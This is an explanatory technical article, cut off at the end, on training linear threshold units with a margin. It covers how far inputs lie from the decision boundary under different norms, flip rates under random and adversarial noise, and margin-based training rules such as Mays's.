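# Training a linear threshold unit with a margin: why it resists small input changes, and where the benefit stops

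## Linear threshold units, sign flips and margins

A linear threshold unit is a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the first trainable classifier of this kind, the perceptron, in the 1950s. "Perceptron" now refers to both the unit and the rule he used to train it. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford called its version Adaline, for "adaptive linear element". Other names for the same function are threshold gate, McCulloch–Pitts neuron and halfspace.

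The output depends only on the sign of the sum, so a unit gives the same answer for a sum of 0.001 as for a sum of 1,000. But a slight change in the inputs could make the first sum negative, while it would hardly affect the second. Training with a margin is a way to keep the sums on the training examples away from zero.

### The unit and its boundary

For inputs x₁ to x_d, weights w₁ to w_d and one further number b, called the bias, the unit computes

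s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and outputs +1 if s is zero or more, −1 otherwise. The sum s is the decision value, and w·x + b is its usual shorthand. Many authors treat the bias as the weight of one extra input that always equals +1, which lets them write the whole sum as w·x. The extra input is a constant, so no disturbance of the real inputs can touch it.

The unit's boundary is the set of inputs for which the decision value is exactly zero. It is a straight line for two inputs, a plane for three, and a hyperplane for more. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) illustrates the two-input case. With x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, the boundary has slope −w₁/w₂ and crosses the vertical axis at −b/w₂. The signs of the weights determine which side gets the output +1.

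Their example has four training inputs at the corners of a square. The unit should output −1 at the top left corner, (−1, +1), and +1 at the other three. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 with bias b = 1 achieve this, giving a decision value of −1 at the top left, 3 at the bottom right and 1 at the other two corners. The boundary is a line rising at 45 degrees that cuts off the top left corner of the square.

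A set of training examples is linearly separable if a single unit can sort it without error. Widrow and Lehr note that a single unit can produce 14 of the 16 possible assignments of outputs to the four corners of a square. The other two are not linearly separable because opposite corners share an output and neighbouring corners differ. Combinations of units can produce them.

A sign flip is a change in the unit's output caused by a change in its input. At the top right corner, (1, 1), the decision value is 1. Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.06 lowers the decision value to 0.94, and the output stays at +1. If the bias is 0.05 instead of 1, the unit still gets all four corners right, so its outputs on the training set are just as good. But its decision value at (1, 1) is only 0.05, and the same small rise in x₂ lowers it to −0.01, which flips the output.

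### Why ordinary training leaves values near zero

Rosenblatt's rule goes through the training examples one at a time and changes the weights only when the output is wrong. If the output is −1 and should be +1, the rule adds the input to the weights; if the output is +1 and should be −1, it subtracts the input. *Margins, Kernels and Non-linear Smoothed Perceptrons* (2015) gives short pseudocode for the procedure, which halts once every sign is right. Block and Novikoff proved in 1962 that it halts after a finite number of corrections if the data are linearly separable. Their theorem concerns only the signs of the decision values, and the stopping test also ignores their size.

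More than one boundary can separate the same data. In the example above, with w₁ and w₂ fixed at 1 and −1, any bias strictly between 0 and 2 separates the corners correctly, and tilting the line gives more solutions. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that separable data usually admit infinitely many separating boundaries, and that intuition favours one well clear of the training points. The perceptron rule keeps the first solution it reaches, even if that boundary passes close to a training point.

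That first solution tends to have a small margin because the corrections for a misclassified example end once its decision value has crossed zero. Each correction moves the value towards the correct side by a fixed step, so if the steps are small compared with the weights, the value ends up only just past zero. Later corrections for other examples may push it further out or drag it back. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) points out that a correction for one example can return others to the wrong side.

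This can happen, but how often is less clear. Rachkovskij, Osipov and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins*, say only that the boundary of a fully trained perceptron may lie arbitrarily close to training examples. Auer, Burgsteiner and Maass (2008), in *A learning rule for very simple universal approximators*, make the stronger claim that training usually leaves quite a few decision values very close to zero, so that a small perturbation of the input might change the sign. Their claim is about a group of units that vote, where training stops once the joint output is right. With a single unit, some runs of the plain rule will end with a comfortable gap between the boundary and the examples, but the rule doesn't guarantee one.

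Small decision values also cause problems during training. If an example lies almost on the boundary and its input fluctuates slightly, the rule may correct the weights on one presentation but not the next. Rachkovskij and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of training without a margin.

### The remedy, and the condition attached to it

The remedy is to require each decision value to lie on the correct side of zero and at least a distance γ, the required margin, away from it. An example with the right sign but a decision value closer to zero than γ still counts as a mistake and triggers a correction. The plain perceptron, by contrast, "does not aim at any margin" (*The Margitron*, 2008). C. H. Mays described a rule with a "dead zone" around zero in the early 1960s, soon after the perceptron and well before the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary farthest from the nearest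 training examples.

In the four-corner example with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, requiring a margin of 1 narrows the possible biases from all values between 0 and 2 to just b = 1. The top right and bottom left corners need a bias of at least 1, and the top left corner needs a bias of at most 1. Setting b = 1 puts the line as far as possible from the three corners nearest to it.

The margin requirement means little, however, unless the size of the weights is limited. Multiplying the weights and bias of the fragile unit with bias 0.05 by 20 raises the decision value at (1, 1) from 0.05 to 1. Every corner now meets the required margin, but the boundary has not moved, so raising x₂ to 1.06 still flips the output. Auer and colleagues therefore keep the weight vector of each unit at length 1. Auer, Burgsteiner and Maass had already noted in an earlier, shorter paper, *Reducing Communication for Distributed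 Learning in Neural Networks*, that scaling up the weights would trivially satisfy the condition without changing the sign on new examples.

### Three quantities called margin

The scaling trick works because "margin" can mean two different quantities, which the lecture notes for Stanford's machine learning course CS229 define separately. The functional margin is the decision value multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the output is right. The required margin γ is the minimum allowed value of this quantity. The geometric margin is the distance from the example to the boundary in input space. Doubling all the weights and the bias doubles the functional margin but does not change the geometric margin. The two are equal when the weight vector, excluding the bias, has length 1.

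An example's distance to the boundary determines how much disturbance it can take. Training can check the required margin with little computation, one example at a time, but the margin stands in for the distance only while the weights stay bounded. Some authors also use "margin" for a whole training set. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines it as the smallest distance from any data point to the boundary, so a single example close to the boundary can determine the margin for a set of thousands.

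"Margin" has another meaning when several classifiers vote. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) define the margin of an example as the share of the vote for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong label. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the vote is correct. If five units vote four to one for the correct label, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

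This lead in the vote does not determine how far the input is from each unit's boundary. Five units may all agree on an input, for a lead of 1, while each has a decision value of only 0.001, and one small change to the input could then reverse all five. Another input may split the units three to two but lie far from every unit's boundary, so that no small change to it would alter the result. Schapire and colleagues connect a large lead with stability under small changes in the weights given to the voters, not under changes in the input.

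### Measuring the size of a change

Whether a change to the input is small depends on how its size is measured. A norm assigns a size to a list of changes, and three norms cover most purposes. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one. The maximum norm is the size of the largest change to any single input value. The sum norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

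The maximum, Euclidean and sum norms can give very different sizes for the same change. If each of a unit's 100 inputs shifts by 0.1, the maximum norm of the change is 0.1, the Euclidean norm is 1 and the sum norm is 10. If one input shifts by 1 and the rest stay the same, all three norms are 1. The maximum norm is suitable for slight noise on every sensor, because the first change is small under that norm. For a fault in one or two sensors, the sum norm is the more natural choice, because under it the second change is smaller than the first.

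The distance to the boundary depends on this choice, so a statement that a unit withstands changes "up to 0.5" is incomplete without the norm. For the unit with bias 1 and the corner (1, 1), the smallest change that brings the decision value to zero has a Euclidean length of about 0.71. Measured by its largest single component, the smallest such change is 0.5, with x₁ falling and x₂ rising by that amount. Measured by the sum of the absolute changes, it is 1. Each distance equals the size of the decision value divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is the norm that matches the way the change is measured.

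### Where such units are in use

The simplest use of a linear threshold unit is as a standalone classifier. Rachkovskij and colleagues recommend linear classifiers trained with a margin for devices with little memory or power, where simplicity matters more than a small gain in accuracy.

The same function also serves as the last layer of a larger network. In linear probing, engineers freeze a trained network and train only a linear classifier on its features, the numbers its earlier layers produce. A readout is a unit, or group of units, that turns an input or a set of features into the output of the whole system. When a readout sits on top of other layers, "the input" means the features, and distance to the boundary is measured in the space of features.

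Engineers have built threshold units as physical devices since the early 1960s. Widrow's group built Madaline I, a machine with 1,000 weights. Each weight was a memistor, a resistor whose value the machine adjusted by electroplating. The machine fed the outputs of a layer of units into a fixed logic element, such as a majority vote. Hard thresholds still appeal to hardware designers because they are easier to compute than the smooth functions used in most neural networks. Auer and colleagues proposed the p-delta rule, a training method for voting units, partly for use on analog chips, where signals are noisy and high precision is hard to achieve.

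The remaining uses are in computational neuroscience. According to Auer and colleagues, a single threshold unit can model quite well whether a biological neuron fires within a few milliseconds, so a pool of units can represent a population of neurons. In the liquid state machine, an established design described in *An Online Structural Plasticity Rule for Generating Better Reservoirs* (2016), a fixed circuit of simulated spiking neurons converts an incoming signal into a constantly changing internal state, and a memoryless readout converts that state into the output. Only the readout needs training for the task. *Liquid State Machine with Dendritically Enhanced Readout for Low-power, Neuromorphic VLSI Implementations* (2014) describes a version whose readout is a layer of voting threshold units trained with the p-delta rule. In a related model of circuits that reproduce learned sequences,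 *Stabilizing patterns in time* attributes resistance to noise to the units' margin divided by the length of their weight vectors.

*Balanced Excitation and Inhibition are Required for High-Capacity, Noise-Robust Neuronal Selectivity* (Rubin, Abbott and Sompolinsky, 2017) distinguishes noise in a neuron's inputs from noise that arises inside the neuron, after the summation. Input noise passes through the weights, so its effect grows in proportion to their length, and larger weights don't help. Noise added after the sum is the same size whatever the weights are, so larger weights do help, because they spread the decision values further apart. The argument for dividing by the length of the weights therefore applies only to disturbances that come in through the inputs, which are the ones that cause sign flips as defined here.

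Those disturbances raise two questions. The first is why requiring a margin helps, including how large a change the margin withstands, in which norm, and what training must do to obtain it. The second is where the benefit stops. Training enforces the margin on the training examples, but not on the new inputs the unit receives in use. The output may also depend on a vote in which some units have more margin than they need and others have none. And if earlier layers compute the features, they can turn a small change in the original input into a large change at the readout.

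## Calculating how much input change a margin withstands

If a unit with 100 inputs and a weight vector of Euclidean length 1 has a decision value of 0.05 on some input vector, it outputs +1. Whether 0.05 is large enough to keep that output from flipping depends on how the inputs are disturbed. For a single unit, we can check this with a short calculation for each kind of disturbance.

### From a change in the inputs to a change in the sum

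Write δ for the list of changes to the inputs, so that x becomes x + δ. With s for the original decision value, the new one is

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ = s + w·δ.

The change δ moves the decision value by w·δ, wherever x lies. To flip the sign, w·δ must have the opposite sign to s and be at least as large in magnitude. Whether a change of size ε can do this depends on how large w·δ can be for that ε.

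Under the maximum norm, a change δ of size ε moves each input by at most ε. Each product w_i δ_i is then at most ε|w_i| in size, so their sum, w·δ, is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Under the sum norm, the |δ_i| add up to ε and each product is at most |δ_i| times the largest absolute weight, so w·δ is at most ε times the largest absolute weight. Under the Euclidean norm, w·δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is at most ε times the length of w.

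Each limit is the size of the change multiplied by some norm of the weights, and that norm of the weights is the dual norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines it, for any norm, as the largest value of |w·v| over all v of size at most 1. With D(w) for the dual norm of the weights and ‖δ‖ for the size of the change,

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ · D(w).

This is Hölder's inequality. It is usually stated for the p-norms, which raise each component to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sets out, the dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Euclidean norm (p = 2) is its own dual, while the maximum norm (p = ∞) and the sum norm (p = 1) are each other's. The sign therefore cannot flip as long as ‖δ‖ · D(w) < |s|, or equivalently ‖δ‖ < |s| / D(w).

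Some input change always reaches this limit exactly. For the Euclidean norm, that change runs along the weight vector towards the boundary. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives it as δ = −(s / ‖w‖²) w, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights. It makes w·δ equal −s, and its length is |s| / ‖w‖. For the maximum norm, every input moves by |s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, in whichever direction pushes the decision value towards zero. For the sum norm, the whole change goes into the input with the largest absolute weight. These are the worst-case perturbations for the three norms, and adversarial training applies the same calculation to every training example.

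No smaller change brings the decision value to zero and this one does, so

distance to the boundary = |w·x + b| / D(w).

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove the formula geometrically for every p-norm. They grow a ball around x until it touches the boundary. Under the maximum norm, the ball is a cube that first touches the boundary at a corner, so the worst change moves every input by the full amount.

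A unit that outputs +1 at exactly zero needs an input change slightly larger than the distance to the boundary to flip from +1 to −1. Most authors count reaching the boundary as a flip, and the difference has no practical effect.

### One decision value, several distances

The unit with 100 inputs has a decision value of 0.05 and a weight vector of length 1, so the input vector's Euclidean distance to the boundary is 0.05. Its distances in the other norms depend on the relative sizes of the weights.

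| Weights (Euclidean length 1, decision value 0.05) | Euclidean distance | Maximum-norm distance | Sum-norm distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 weights equal 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 25 weights equal 0.2, the rest 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| One weight equals 1, the rest 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If all the weights are equal, their absolute values add up to 10, and an adversary can bring the decision value to zero by shifting every input by 0.005 in the right direction. If only one weight is nonzero, the adversary has to shift that input by 0.05, ten times as much, because shifting the other 99 has no effect.

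The order is reversed when only one sensor is faulty. With equal weights, a single input has to be off by 0.5 to flip the output by itself. With one dominant weight, an error of 0.05 is enough if it is in that weight's input, though errors of any size in the other inputs have no effect.

The gap between the Euclidean distance and the per-input shift widens with the number of inputs. With 10,000 equal weights and the same vector length, each weight is 0.01 and their sum is 100, so a shift of 0.0005 on every input cancels a decision value of 0.05. The Euclidean distance is still 0.05. Zhao regards this as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents: when a classifier relies on many weak features, small changes to each of them add up.

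### Why the required margin needs a limit on the weights

In the four-corner example, scaling up the weights raised the decision value without moving the boundary. Tripling all the weights and the bias triples both |s| and D(w) in the distance formula for any norm, so the distance stays the same.

A required margin γ therefore guarantees a distance of γ / D(w) on the examples that meet it, which is a definite number only if D(w) is bounded. If training keeps D(w) at or below B, the distance is at least γ / B. Another approach is to fix γ and find the smallest weights that still meet it. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* gives a lemma, credited to Ben-Tal and colleagues, that the linear classifier that withstands the largest change on its training set is the one with the smallest norm among those that satisfy the margin constraints.

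The right norm to bound also depends on the input changes expected. Keeping each weight vector at Euclidean length 1, as Auer and colleagues do, makes γ a Euclidean distance. But the absolute weights of such a vector with d components can sum to anything from 1 to √d. With 100 inputs, the sum can reach 10, as it does when all weights are equal. The same γ then guarantees resistance only to changes smaller than γ/10 per input when every input changes. If small errors are expected on all inputs at once, it is better to bound the sum of the absolute weights.

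Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, note that margins scale with the length of the input vectors, and divide γ by the radius R of a ball that contains all the inputs. A distance of 0.05 is large for inputs of length 0.1 but small for inputs of length 50. For a physical disturbance, the distance should instead be compared with the size of that disturbance in the same units.

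### The bias, and other inputs that cannot change

Changing the inputs does not change the bias, so the distance formula includes the bias in the numerator but leaves it out of the norm in the denominator.

When a program stores the bias as the weight of a constant extra input, it is easy to include the bias in the norm by mistake, which makes the calculated distance too small. For the four-corner unit with bias 1, the Euclidean distance at (1, 1) comes out as 1/√3, about 0.58, instead of the correct 0.71. The error grows with the bias. If the other weights have a Euclidean norm of 1 and the bias is 10, the calculated distance is about a tenth of the true one. Large biases are common when all the inputs lie far from zero on the same side, as raw temperatures or pixel brightnesses often do.

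Including the bias in the norm by mistake errs on the safe side, because it underestimates the input change a unit withstands. A training rule that bounds the length of the full list of weights, bias included, also bounds the length of the real weights, so its guarantee still holds but is weaker than it could be. The mistake matters more when comparing units, because a unit with a large bias will look fragile next to one without. In an analog circuit, though, the "constant" input may be a reference voltage that drifts, and then its weight does belong in the norm.

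The same reasoning covers any disturbance that affects only some of the inputs. If only 25 of the 100 inputs can change and all weights are 0.1, their weights have Euclidean length 0.5, and the distance rises from 0.05 to 0.1. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give the general rule for the Euclidean norm. If a disturbance can move the input only within a subspace, such as a plane, the divisor is the length of the part of w that lies in that subspace.

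They then consider an adversary who picks the worst change within a random subspace. If the subspace has k of the d dimensions, the adversary must move the input about √(d/k) times as far as an unrestricted adversary would. For k of 250 or more, this estimate is accurate to within about 15% with high probability. An adversary confined to 1% of the dimensions thus needs a change only ten times as long, so blocking most directions of attack protects less than one might expect.

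### Random noise on every input

The distance to the boundary measures how large a change an input can withstand in the worst case, when the change points straight at the boundary. Sensor noise is not chosen to be the worst case, so the right measure for it is the probability that it flips the output.

Suppose each input picks up an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The shift w·δ is then a weighted sum of independent Gaussian errors. Such a sum is itself Gaussian, with standard deviation σ‖w‖, a step that also appears in the proofs of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The output flips when this shift is larger than |s| and points the wrong way. With m for the Euclidean distance |s| / ‖w‖,

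probability of a flip = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The length of the weights has cancelled here too, so the tripled unit flips exactly as often as the original.

In the example, m = 0.05. With σ = 0.02 on every input, m/σ is 2.5 and the flip probability is 0.6%. If training had left the decision value at 0.001, m/σ would be 0.05 and the flip probability would be 48%.

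The probability that noise flips the output falls much faster than the distance grows. It is 16% at a distance of 0.02, 2.3% at 0.04, and about three in ten million at 0.1. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) points out that, for a linear boundary with two inputs, the distance to the nearest flip grows linearly as a point moves away from the boundary, while the effect of Gaussian uncertainty decays exponentially. A modest increase in margin can therefore remove nearly all the flips caused by noise, but the input change an adversary needs grows only in proportion to the margin.

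Gaussian noise can be much longer than the distance to the boundary and still rarely flip the output. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) gives the expected squared length of Gaussian noise on d inputs as dσ². For 100 inputs and σ = 0.02, the typical length is 0.2, four times the distance to the boundary, yet only 0.6% of noisy inputs flip because nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. Only the component along w can flip the output, and its standard deviation is 0.02 however many inputs there are. With 10,000 inputs, the typical noise length would be 2 and the flip probability would still be 0.6%, but an adversary could flip the output with a change one fortieth as long as the noise.

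These calculations assume that the errors are independent. Franceschi and colleagues treat the general case, in which the standard deviation of the shift depends on how the errors vary together as well as on their size. For example, a drifting power supply might add the same Gaussian error, again with standard deviation 0.02, to all 100 inputs. With equal weights of 0.1, the shift is 10 times the common error, so its standard deviation is 0.2 and the flip probability rises from 0.6% to 40%. If instead half the weights are +0.1 and half are −0.1, the common error cancels and the output never flips. Both units have the same Euclidean distance of 0.05, so when errors are correlated, estimating the flip probability also requires the standard deviation of w·δ, calculated from how the errors vary together.

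Rounding is another common disturbance. If a converter rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 0.02, each error is between −0.01 and 0.01. The equal-weights unit has a maximum-norm distance of 0.005, so the worst combination of rounding errors would flip its output. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over that range, however, the shift has a standard deviation of about 0.006, and a flip would need a shift of more than eight standard deviations. The unit with a single weight has no such gap between the worst case and the typical one, because it has no other errors to average out. Its output withstands any error up to 0.05, whether the error is random or chosen to cause a flip.

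Franceschi and colleagues checked their analysis on a linear classifier that separates handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. For each of 1,000 test images and a range of p-norms, they searched for the size of uniform random noise at which 1.5% of noisy copies cross the decision boundary. They also estimated this size using only the distance to the boundary, the number of inputs, and one constant fitted to the data. The estimates closely matched the measured sizes for every norm they tried.

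### How far a random direction has to go

Another way to compare random input changes with adversarial ones is to move the input in a random direction until the output flips. If v is a random direction of length 1 and w also has length 1, then w·v is typically about 1/√d in size. The input must move a distance of m divided by that size, which is roughly √d times the distance to the boundary. In the example, this is about 0.5 instead of 0.05.

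This estimate is rough because the length needed to reach the boundary varies greatly between directions. With 100 inputs, half of all directions need a length of more than about 0.74, and those nearly parallel to the boundary need far more. For a single random direction, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues gives bounds of about 0.3 and about 33 times √d·m that hold with 90% probability. The theorem also allows movement both ways along the line. A disturbance that always pushes in one direction points away from the boundary half the time, and then no length is enough to reach it.

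The relation is much tighter for the length at which a fixed share of random directions flip the output. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) use a share of 1% in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. A random step of length η shifts the decision value by an amount with standard deviation η/√d, and a Gaussian variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time. The length at which 1% of directions flip the output is therefore √d·m / 2.33, or about 0.21 for the unit with 100 inputs.

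Their measurements fit this well. They trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten fours from fives on 2,000 images, each scaled to length 1, and it misclassified 7% of test images. The average distance to the boundary was 0.08, while random steps had to reach an average length of 0.97 before 1% of them changed the output. The ratio of these lengths is about 12, which matches √784 / 2.33 for images of 28 by 28 pixels. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72. Random noise therefore had to be longer than this distance to change 1% of outputs, while a change chosen to cross the boundary needed to be only about a ninth as long as this distance on average.

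### Working back from a flip rate to a distance

Under independent Gaussian noise, the flip probability depends only on m/σ, so m can also be calculated from the error rate at a known σ. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives the example of a linear model that errs on 1% of noisy copies of an input at σ = 0.1, whose boundary must be about 0.23 from that input.

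When the weights are hard to read, as in an analog device, one can estimate an input's distance from the boundary by adding noise of known strength to the input many times and counting how often the output changes. For the unit with m = 0.05 and σ = 0.02, 10,000 noisy copies produce about 62 flips, give or take 8, which determines the distance to within about 2%. The noise has to be strong enough to cause some flips. If σ were 0.01, 10,000 copies would probably produce none, and one would learn only that the distance is more than about 0.035.

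*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* extends the idea to any classifier. A smoothed version of the classifier outputs whichever answer is most common among noisy copies of the input, and the paper's theorem uses the frequencies of the answers to calculate a Euclidean distance within which the smoothed output cannot change. For a single linear unit, this distance is exactly m. Smoothing with symmetrical noise does not move the unit's boundary, so it can measure the distance but not increase it.

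### The check to run on a trained unit

The figure to examine after training is the distance from held-out examples to the boundary. Multiplying each example's decision value by its correct label and dividing by the dual norm of the weights, excluding the bias, gives this distance if the output is right and a negative number if it is wrong. Raw decision values cannot replace this distance because they grow with the weights.

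The choice of norm depends on the expected disturbance. If preprocessing divides each input by its standard deviation, distances in the processed inputs are in standard deviations rather than physical units such as volts or degrees. Dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its input before taking the norm gives the distance in physical units.

Once the distances are known, one can plot, for every ε, the share of input vectors that lie within ε of the boundary or on the wrong side of it. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) finds that, for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses this curve. The distances for one unit can therefore be computed once and multiplied by a constant to get those in any other norm. When two units are compared, the choice of norm can change which looks better. The equal-weights unit withstands smaller changes than the single-weight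 unit in the maximum norm, but larger ones in the sum norm. A unit that withstands changes up to ε in the maximum norm also withstands changes up to ε in the Euclidean and sum norms, because no single component can change by more than the whole vector does. The converse does not hold, and when the vector has many components, a unit that withstands ε in the Euclidean or sum norm often withstands much less in the maximum norm.

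Calculating how much input change the unit withstands requires the full distribution of distances to the boundary. The smallest distance may reflect one mislabelled example, and the average can hide a large group of inputs close to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues use the average in their 2015 analysis and distinguish it from the minimum that support vector machines maximise. If every input lies 0.05 from the boundary, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 flips 0.6% of outputs. If half the inputs lie at 0.001 and half at 0.099, the average distance is still 0.05, but the same noise flips 24%. For Gaussian noise, the best single summary is the expected share of flips, which is the average of Φ(−m/σ) over the held-out inputs.

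If the distances to the boundary are all too small, the cause may be the data rather than the training. When both classes are equally common and the unit makes no errors, the average Euclidean distance cannot exceed half the distance between the two class means, because the bias cancels and w can at best point straight from one mean to the other. Fawzi and colleagues give an example with 5 by 5 pixel images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. The background is 0.02 above zero in one class and 0.02 below it in the other. A linear unit can separate the classes perfectly, but only by overall brightness, and every image then lies 0.1 from the boundary. No error-free linear unit achieves a larger average distance. Shifting every pixel by just over 0.02 toward the other class flips the output, although the line stays plainly visible. A larger distance would require different features.

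## Training a unit to keep its decision value away from zero

When the data allow a comfortable distance between the inputs and the boundary, the training rule determines whether the unit achieves that distance. Each rule below uses an input x, its correct label y (+1 or −1), the decision value s and the functional margin ys. Unless the bias appears separately, it is the weight of a constant input, so s = w·x.

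### From correcting signs to correcting small values

In this notation, the perceptron rule corrects an example whenever ys is zero or less, by replacing w with

w + ηyx,

where η is the step size. Training ends after a full pass without a correction.

Mays's increment rule, from his 1963 doctoral thesis, adds the dead zone between −γ and γ. A program needs only one test: if ys < γ, replace w with

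w + ηyx / ‖x‖².

Each correction is divided by the squared length of the input, so it moves that example's decision value by exactly η towards the correct side, however long the input is.

Take a unit with weights (1, 0), no bias, and an example A at (0.02, 1) with label +1. The decision value for A is 0.02, which has the correct sign, so the perceptron rule leaves the weights unchanged. A margin rule with γ = 0.05 and a step of 0.1 changes them, because 0.02 is below γ. A's length is almost exactly 1, so dividing by its squared length makes little difference, and the new weights are (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0.02, 1) = (1.002, 0.1). Dividing them by their length, 1.007, gives (0.995, 0.099). The distance from A to the boundary rises from 0.02 to about 0.12. If noise lowers the first input from 0.02 to −0.01, the old weights give −0.01 and flip the output, while the new ones give 0.09.

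Mays's thesis also contains a "modified relaxation" rule, which runs the same test but corrects in proportion to the error. It replaces w with w + η(y − s)x / ‖x‖², so the decision value moves a fraction η of the way to its target of +1 or −1. For A, η = 0.1 raises the value from 0.02 to 0.118. If the dead zone is infinitely wide, this becomes the Widrow–Hoff rule, which corrects every example every time. That rule pulls a decision value of 3 back towards 1, and it can fail to find a separating boundary when one exists. According to Widrow and Lehr, there was no consensus in 1990 on which of Mays's two rules was better.

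### Keeping the weights from growing

The correction for A can bring other examples closer to the boundary. Suppose the training set also contains an example B at (0.1, −1), again with label +1. Its distance to the boundary was 0.1 before the correction and is 0.0002 after it. B now needs a correction, which moves the boundary back toward A. The outcome depends on the step size and on whether the program rescales the weights to length 1 after each correction.

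| Rule, starting from w = (1, 0) | Corrections | Final distance of A | Final distance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Margin 0.05, step 0.1, no rescaling | 85 | 0.086 | 0.034 |
| Margin 0.05, step 0.1, rescaling | never stops | – | – |
| Margin 0.05, step 0.01, rescaling | 4 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

Without rescaling, the weights grow until a step of 0.1 is small compared with them, and then training stops. B's final decision value of 0.051 meets the requirement, but the weight vector has grown to a length of 1.51, so B is only 0.034 from the boundary. With rescaling and the same step, each correction for one example pushes the other back into the dead zone, so training never stops. With a step of 0.01, the boundary ends up between the two examples, 0.06 from each, which is the largest distance that any boundary through the origin can give both.

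Mays proved that his increment rule separates any linearly separable training set in a finite number of steps. The standard argument for rules of this kind also shows how much distance they guarantee. Suppose that no input is longer than 1, that the weights start at zero, and that some weight vector u of length 1 puts every example at least M from the boundary. Each correction adds ηyx, which raises the component of w along u by at least ηM. It also raises the squared length of w by at most 2ηγ + η², because the rule only makes corrections when ys is below γ. After k corrections, therefore,

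kηM ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √(k(2ηγ + η²)).

The left side grows in proportion to k and the right side only with its square root, so k cannot exceed (1 + 2γ/η) / M². The same two inequalities limit the final length of the weights to (2γ + η) / M. Every example therefore ends at least

γM / (2γ + η)

from the boundary. For the plain perceptron γ is zero, so the guaranteed distance is zero. With γ = 0.05 and η = 0.1 it is a quarter of M, and with γ = 1 and the same step it is 48% of M, at the price of a limit of 21/M² corrections instead of 2/M².

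These guarantees depend on γ and η only through their ratio. If the weights start at zero, multiplying both by ten produces exactly the same sequence of boundaries, with weights ten times as long. Logging the length of the weights alongside the decision values can reveal this kind of growth. If both rise but their ratio stays constant, the unit is not becoming more resistant to input changes.

Rescaling after every correction gives a stronger guarantee: if training stops, every training example is at least γ from the boundary. With inputs of length 1 and any labelled example yx as the starting weights, training always stops if γ + η/2 is less than M, because each correction then turns w towards u by at least a fixed amount. In the table, M is 0.06, so a step of 0.01 meets this condition (γ + η/2 = 0.055) but a step of 0.1 does not (γ + η/2 = 0.1). The p-delta rule of Auer and colleagues applies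 a similar correction to several voting units and moves the length of each weight vector slightly back towards 1.

### Errors in the weights

Mays also showed that the dead zone makes a unit less sensitive to errors in its weights, which mattered for machines that stored each weight as a physical resistance. This is because w and x play the same role in w·x, so the calculation for input changes also applies to weight errors, with w and x swapped. If the weights change by a list of errors e while the input stays the same, the decision value changes by e·x. The smallest weight error that brings the decision value to zero therefore has Euclidean length |s| / ‖x‖.

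With weights (1, 0), an error of 0.02 in the second weight is enough to bring the decision value for example A to zero. After the correction and rescaling, it takes an error of about 0.12. In a unit with 100 inputs that are each +1 or −1, errors of up to 0.005 in every weight can shift the decision value by at most 0.5. Requiring a margin above 0.5 therefore prevents these errors from flipping the unit's output on the training examples.

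Input noise cannot change the constant input, but the bias can drift like any other weight, so the constant input counts towards ‖x‖ in this calculation. If each weight drifts by a fixed amount, doubling all the weights doubles the drift that the unit tolerates, although it does not help against input changes. If the errors are a percentage of each weight, as with resistors of 1% tolerance, doubling the weights also doubles the errors, so it has no benefit.

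Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, use the same linearity to explain why a large margin protects a classifier against limited computational precision. Colussi and Pallottino (1968) had already turned the idea into a training procedure. They defined a weight tolerance suited to real components, then trained with a series of increasing dead zones to find the weights with the greatest tolerance. They tested the procedure on the binary functions of five variables, in simulation on an IBM 7094.

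### Asking for the largest distance directly

Raising γ until training fails is a slow way to find the widest margin. Physicists who studied the perceptron as a model of memory developed more direct methods, including Minover, which always corrects the example with the smallest ys. Imhoff (1995), in *A polynomial training algorithm for calculating perceptrons of optimal stability*, points out that Minover and the related method AdaTron only approximate the best solution. Their training times also grow without limit as the number of random examples approaches twice the number of inputs, which is the most that a unit with many inputs can typically separate.

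The hard-margin support vector machine states the goal as an optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example.

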